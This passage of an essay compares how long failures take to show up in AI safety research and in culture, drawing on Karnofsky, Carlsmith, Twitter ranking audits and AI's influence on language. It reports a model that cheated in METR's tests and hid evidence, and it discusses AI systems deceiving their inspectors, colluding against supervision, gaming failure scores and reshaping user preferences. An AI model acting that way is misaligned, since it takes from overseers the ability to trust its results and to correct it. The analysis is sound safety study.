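Karnofsky compares the third problem to studying human medicine with only mice. When he wrote in 2022, AI systems were too weak to deceive their supervisors in the ways that worried him. The problem has eased since then. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests and tried to hide evidence, so researchers can now study this kind of misbehaviour directly, but not yet in systems that could seriously threaten human control.

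AI systems far beyond human ability might behave in ways nobody can anticipate. They might coordinate so well that people could not use one to supervise another, or they might rearrange their own internals to mislead people who inspect them.

Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that combines these worries. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want only to please the child, and some want to steal the money. The child has to choose using interviews and work trials that the child designs, and all three kinds of applicant can do well in them.

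AI safety problems make every part of detection time worse. The outcome that matters may come only after people have handed over control, it may happen only once, and an AI system that took control could also alter the record. A company that has had no catastrophe cannot yet tell whether its safety research is good or it has been lucky, much as owners of buildings with combustible cladding could not tell whether their buildings were safe or they had been lucky. Wentworth describes cases like these, where trial and error fails.

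Researchers can test a good deal in the meantime. They can try out methods that depend on understanding a model's internals on current models, where a failure does little harm. They can also train a small model to deceive and see whether their tools catch it. Karnofsky himself favours both approaches, along with random audits in which people check a few of an AI's answers with extra effort. These tests can show fairly quickly that a method is bad. A good result is weaker evidence, because it may not carry over to a more capable system with more to gain from deceiving its testers.

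### Ten failures out of ten

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, the field might keep up with the rest of AI. In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, in which people run experiments on models and measure the results, from conceptual research, which is closer to philosophy or forecasting. One conceptual question is whether a technique that works on weak systems should be expected to work on powerful ones, and people can judge the answer only by weighing the argument. Carlsmith thinks it is much harder to tell whether an AI has done conceptual research well. He is more hopeful about automating empirical research first, partly because it could produce better tools for checking the rest.

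In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, which are AI agents that do safety research, had mitigated all ten of the failures they were given as targets. Ten successes are less likely than one to be luck, and they are evidence that AI can do at least some safety research, such as reducing a known fault that somebody has specified and can measure.

The count is less informative about failures in general. Even if the ten were a random sample, ten successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. They cannot have been a random sample of everything that might go wrong, because people can only target failures they have noticed. If engineers in the 1920s had drawn up such a list from complaints about how engines ran, it would not have included lead in petrol.

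A lower failure score also doesn't solve the Armstrong problem, because a model may have stopped misbehaving altogether or only in situations that resemble the test. Outsiders could help determine which by testing the repaired models on new cases that neither the agents nor Anthropic had chosen, and by repeating the tests months later, after further training. An agent rewarded for lowering a score has the same incentive as the developers in Wentworth's software company, who removed the error messages without fixing the errors.

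If conceptual work on AI safety were stated as mathematics, Lean could quickly check a proof that an AI system is safe, but this would confirm only that the conclusion followed from the definitions. Somebody would still have to write a definition of "safe" that matched what people meant by it. Even in mathematics, where the meanings were already precise, careful experts made mistakes in 11 of 50 statements.

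This imbalance matters more as AI produces more research. Agents that work ten times as fast could test ten times as many fixes for known failures, and people would learn within days which ones lowered the measured failure rate. The agents would also produce ten times as many arguments about future systems, but people would have no faster way to find out which were wrong. A company under pressure to show progress would find it easy to report the successful fixes and assume that its understanding of future systems was keeping pace.

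### Profile

| | Machine-checked proofs | Benchmark results | Experiments | Theories and conceptual AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Hours to days for correctness; years for general acceptance | Hours for a score; months or years until somebody finds a flaw in the test | Years until somebody repeats them; about three years on average for papers that journals retract, and 18 for the Aβ*56 paper | Decades for a theory of disease; for AI safety, perhaps not until people have given up control |
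| Comparable outcomes | Hundreds of results in one release | Hundreds or thousands of tasks | Few or no repeats of most findings | A handful of trials for a theory; possibly a single outcome for AI safety |
| Ambiguity | Very low for the proof; higher for whether the formal statement means what people intended | Low for the score; high for what it says about real work | High for one failed repeat; lower for a pattern across many | Very high, since supporters can explain most failures, and good behaviour may be concealment |
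| Independence of the record | High, since anyone can rerun the check; lower where an AI system writes the statement | Lower where the model has seen the tasks or can tamper with the scoring | High for outside repeats; low for a laboratory's own images and data | Low where developers judge their own systems, and lower still if AI does the judging |

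## Culture

Some changes in a culture, meaning the beliefs, values, habits and art that a group shares, show up in official figures within a year. People may still argue for generations about whether those changes were good or bad, because they don't agree on what would settle the question. By contrast, researchers may wait decades to learn whether a theory of Alzheimer's disease is right, but they agree that the test is whether patients get better.

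### Failures that people cannot agree on

A pension fund's failure to pay comes late, but everyone agrees that it is a failure. Nearly everybody also agrees on Christiano's hard-to-measure goals, such as reducing crime. Governments count births every year and miss very few, but people disagree about whether a low birth rate is a failure. In South Korea, where the rate has fallen below one child per woman, some people see a society dying out and others see women finally having a choice. Fifty more years of figures would not settle this argument. The formula for detection time assumes that the inspector can recognize a failure, so it can't be applied here until people agree on what counts as one.

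A change can also alter the standard by which people judge it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objects that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right. Few people today can recite a long poem, but hardly anyone who grew up with books misses the skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the same point about values. Culture shapes the preferences that people use to judge it, and many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

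Suppose that 10% of adults have no close human friend and that 90% of those people are unhappy about it. A survey would find 9% of adults unhappy for this reason. Twenty years later, 30% of adults have no close human friend, but most of them talk to AI companions, and only 30% of those without a close human friend are unhappy about it. The survey would find 9% again, with truthful answers and no falsified data.

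### What users read and what they say they want

Companies can measure some reactions to culture within seconds. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting what each user would repost, reply to or linger over. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted what this ranking showed them. For the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranking and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about these tweets in random order.

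| Twitter's ranking compared with newest first | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking looked like a success by that measure, but users wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it.

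An obvious fix is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each user had rated best. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the ranking dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Some people would call that a success because users got what they asked for, and others would call it an echo chamber. An AI system rewarded for users' stated satisfaction could also raise it by changing what they want.

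The audit covered about twenty tweets per person at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall. The comparison may also drift over time, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, which gradually changes the newest-first feed too.

### Whether AI makes people write alike

Several controlled experiments suggest that AI help makes different people's work more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the best known. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays people wrote with an AI model were less varied as a group. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas improved individual short stories but made them more alike. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that AI kept the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

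A newer experiment shows that much depends on what the AI does. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors and explanations from an AI, and some invented their own metaphors and had the AI help only with the explanations. To measure sameness, the researchers used software that represents each metaphor as a point, with similar meanings close together, and scored how close each metaphor lay to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher score means a less varied collection.

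| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polished the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made both groups' metaphors more alike, while AI polishing had little effect on them. But when the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the polished answers were also more alike. They then had AI models imitate every participant, using each person's age, education, first language and other details. The most varied of these simulations was only about 75% as varied as the people who worked alone.

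Independent judges who did not know which answers had involved AI tended to rate a writer's work as more creative when AI had supplied the idea. Each writer therefore has a reason to use AI ideas, even though they make the collection as a whole less varied. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one short task.

Dong and Yakura value variety because varied ideas feed innovation. Sameness is therefore an indicator of reduced innovation, which may take decades to appear, and nobody knows how much a rise from 0.42 to 0.46 would matter. In some writing, such as safety instructions, sameness is an advantage. The experiments may also soon be out of date. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most of them leave a person in charge while AI makes suggestions, whereas in newer arrangements AI does most of the writing and a person steps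 in at one stage.

### From chatbots into speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain English words, such as "delve", far more than people did, and these words soon spread through written work. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. But writers can paste in AI's words without adopting them, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether AI changes how people express themselves.

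Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed podcasts for *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, whose current version covers 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation up to April 2026. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%) some 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

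In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

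People also pushed back. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, as the public learned to recognise it as an AI word, and in the latest months it was about 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. Within about two years, people had corrected the change they noticed, but words that attracted less notice, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. Measuring AI's influence by "delve" alone would now wrongly suggest that the influence had vanished.

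Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent record of how people would speak without AI. Researchers can still compare new speech with old recordings, but they will have more trouble finding speakers whom AI has not influenced, directly or through other people.

### Hanson's case that cultures have lost their correction

The economist Robin Hanson worries about slow feedback for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humanity succeeded because cultures evolved by natural selection. Groups lived in different ways, and those that lived badly disappeared. This process keeps working only if cultures vary and face enough selection pressure to keep up with changes in their norms and surroundings.

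In Hanson's account, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. If one adopted harmful norms, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and its neighbours replaced it. Since then those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture of the world's elites. Cultures now change quickly but rarely die. The main remaining correction is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have an effect. Hanson exempts technology and business practices, where people can easily try alternatives. He worries about norms that individuals find hard to change alone, such as those that affect family size.

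Hanson's standard of failure is whether a group lasts. Few people would measure a good way of life by its survival, but he replies that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve anything else its members wanted. His example of correction is the growth of small religious groups such as the Amish, whose population doubles about every twenty years. At that rate the Amish, who now number roughly 400,000, would reach 13 billion in three centuries if their children stayed and nothing else changed.

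Hanson's figure for the delay has much weaker support. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he suggests that cultures now take about 275 years to correct mistakes they once corrected in about 50. The figure is the median answer from five AI language models, so it is a guess with no historical data behind it. A reader there objected that high-fertility groups already exist and may outcompete the others, which is the selection Hanson wants.

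*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, doubts that anyone can project population a century or two past about 2080 and questions Hanson's forecast that innovation will stall as populations shrink. It quotes Robert Boyd, a scholar of cultural evolution, who thinks universities and similar institutions have made science less dependent on the number of people. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

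Cultures may also be less uniform than Hanson claims. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, report that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations still have more diverse cultures, despite pressures to converge. Their evidence, which includes folklore, music and attitudes, counts against a complete monoculture. But people can keep their own songs and stories while their ideas about family size converge.

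### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues also see cultures as evolving, but they expect AI to remove a check that still limits the damage from harmful ideologies. Until now ideas have needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers ran out of them. If AI systems come to write, recommend and consume most of culture, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. AI might also produce and test new variants faster than people can build up resistance, as they slowly did with spam email.

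The researchers' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. They say the harm was small.

In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, most indicators would look good. People might make more art than ever, even as their art became a small part of a culture that AI mostly produced. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which they describe as in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. A count of books or festivals would reflect the vibrancy but not the marginal position.

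The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI would remove an old constraint on culture, but argues that people will decide what sells if they still own most of the wealth. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. The problem would also develop slowly, so people could study it and respond with AI's help as it emerged.

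This reply works well for harms that people can see and agree on, such as addiction, but less well if people's standards for harm change. The same writer found one version of the argument more convincing than expected. In it, people adopt beliefs that excuse handing more control to AI, and prefer AI products that play down the risks. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues add that the reply relies on people keeping their economic power, which AI may also weaken. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares such replies to a shell game, because critics trust the economy to protect culture, or the state to protect the economy, when all three would need people less. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

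### Alarms that came to nothing

Past alarms about new media are a reason for doubt. In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code. After going through his papers, the researcher Carol Tilley reported in 2012 that he had altered and invented evidence. Many people also feared that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers towards extremism. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere. Another team changed users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months during an American election and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

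These results should lower anyone's confidence in the next alarm. But three months is a short time, and an experiment that changes some users' feeds can't show how ranking changes what everyone posts. An alarm can also seem false because people stopped caring about what they lost, as with the king's warning in Plato's story.

### What could be tested, and how soon

| Claim | Possible test | Time needed |
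|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking shows people political posts they don't want | Repeat the Twitter audit on other platforms | Weeks |
| AI ideas make a group's work more alike | Randomly assign AI help for a year, then have everyone work without it | One to two years |
| People reject AI influence once they notice it | Tell some people which words AI favours and follow their speech | One to three years |
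| People copy those who use AI in ways that help them flourish | Follow the same households and record whom they imitate | Five to ten years |
| Cultures correct mistakes more slowly than they used to | Compare how long harmful customs lasted in different centuries | A few years for past customs; centuries for present ones |
| AI lets ideas that harm people go on spreading | Track how much of culture AI makes, selects and consumes | Years for the share; unknown for the harm |

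The last three tests need a definition of harm or flourishing. Researchers could record what people today think would count as failure in twenty years, ask again then, and judge the result by both sets of answers. A large gap between the two would show that the standard had changed, although people would still have to decide which to trust.

### Profile

| | Posts and recommendations | Language and variety of ideas | Values and ways of life |
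|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Seconds for engagement; minutes for a survey | One or two years for words to spread; perhaps decades for any effect on innovation | Decades to centuries |
| Comparable outcomes | Millions of posts a day | Hundreds of thousands of podcasts, but a few AI models influence many of the speakers | Few cultures, and they copy one another |
| Ambiguity | Moderate, since what people read and what they say they want differ | Low for whether a word has spread; high for whether sameness does harm | Very high, because people don't agree on what failure is and their standards change |
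| Independence of the record | Low for a platform's own figures; higher for outside audits | High for recordings made before chatbots; falling for newer speech and text | High for births and deaths; low for people's judgments, which the culture itself shapes |
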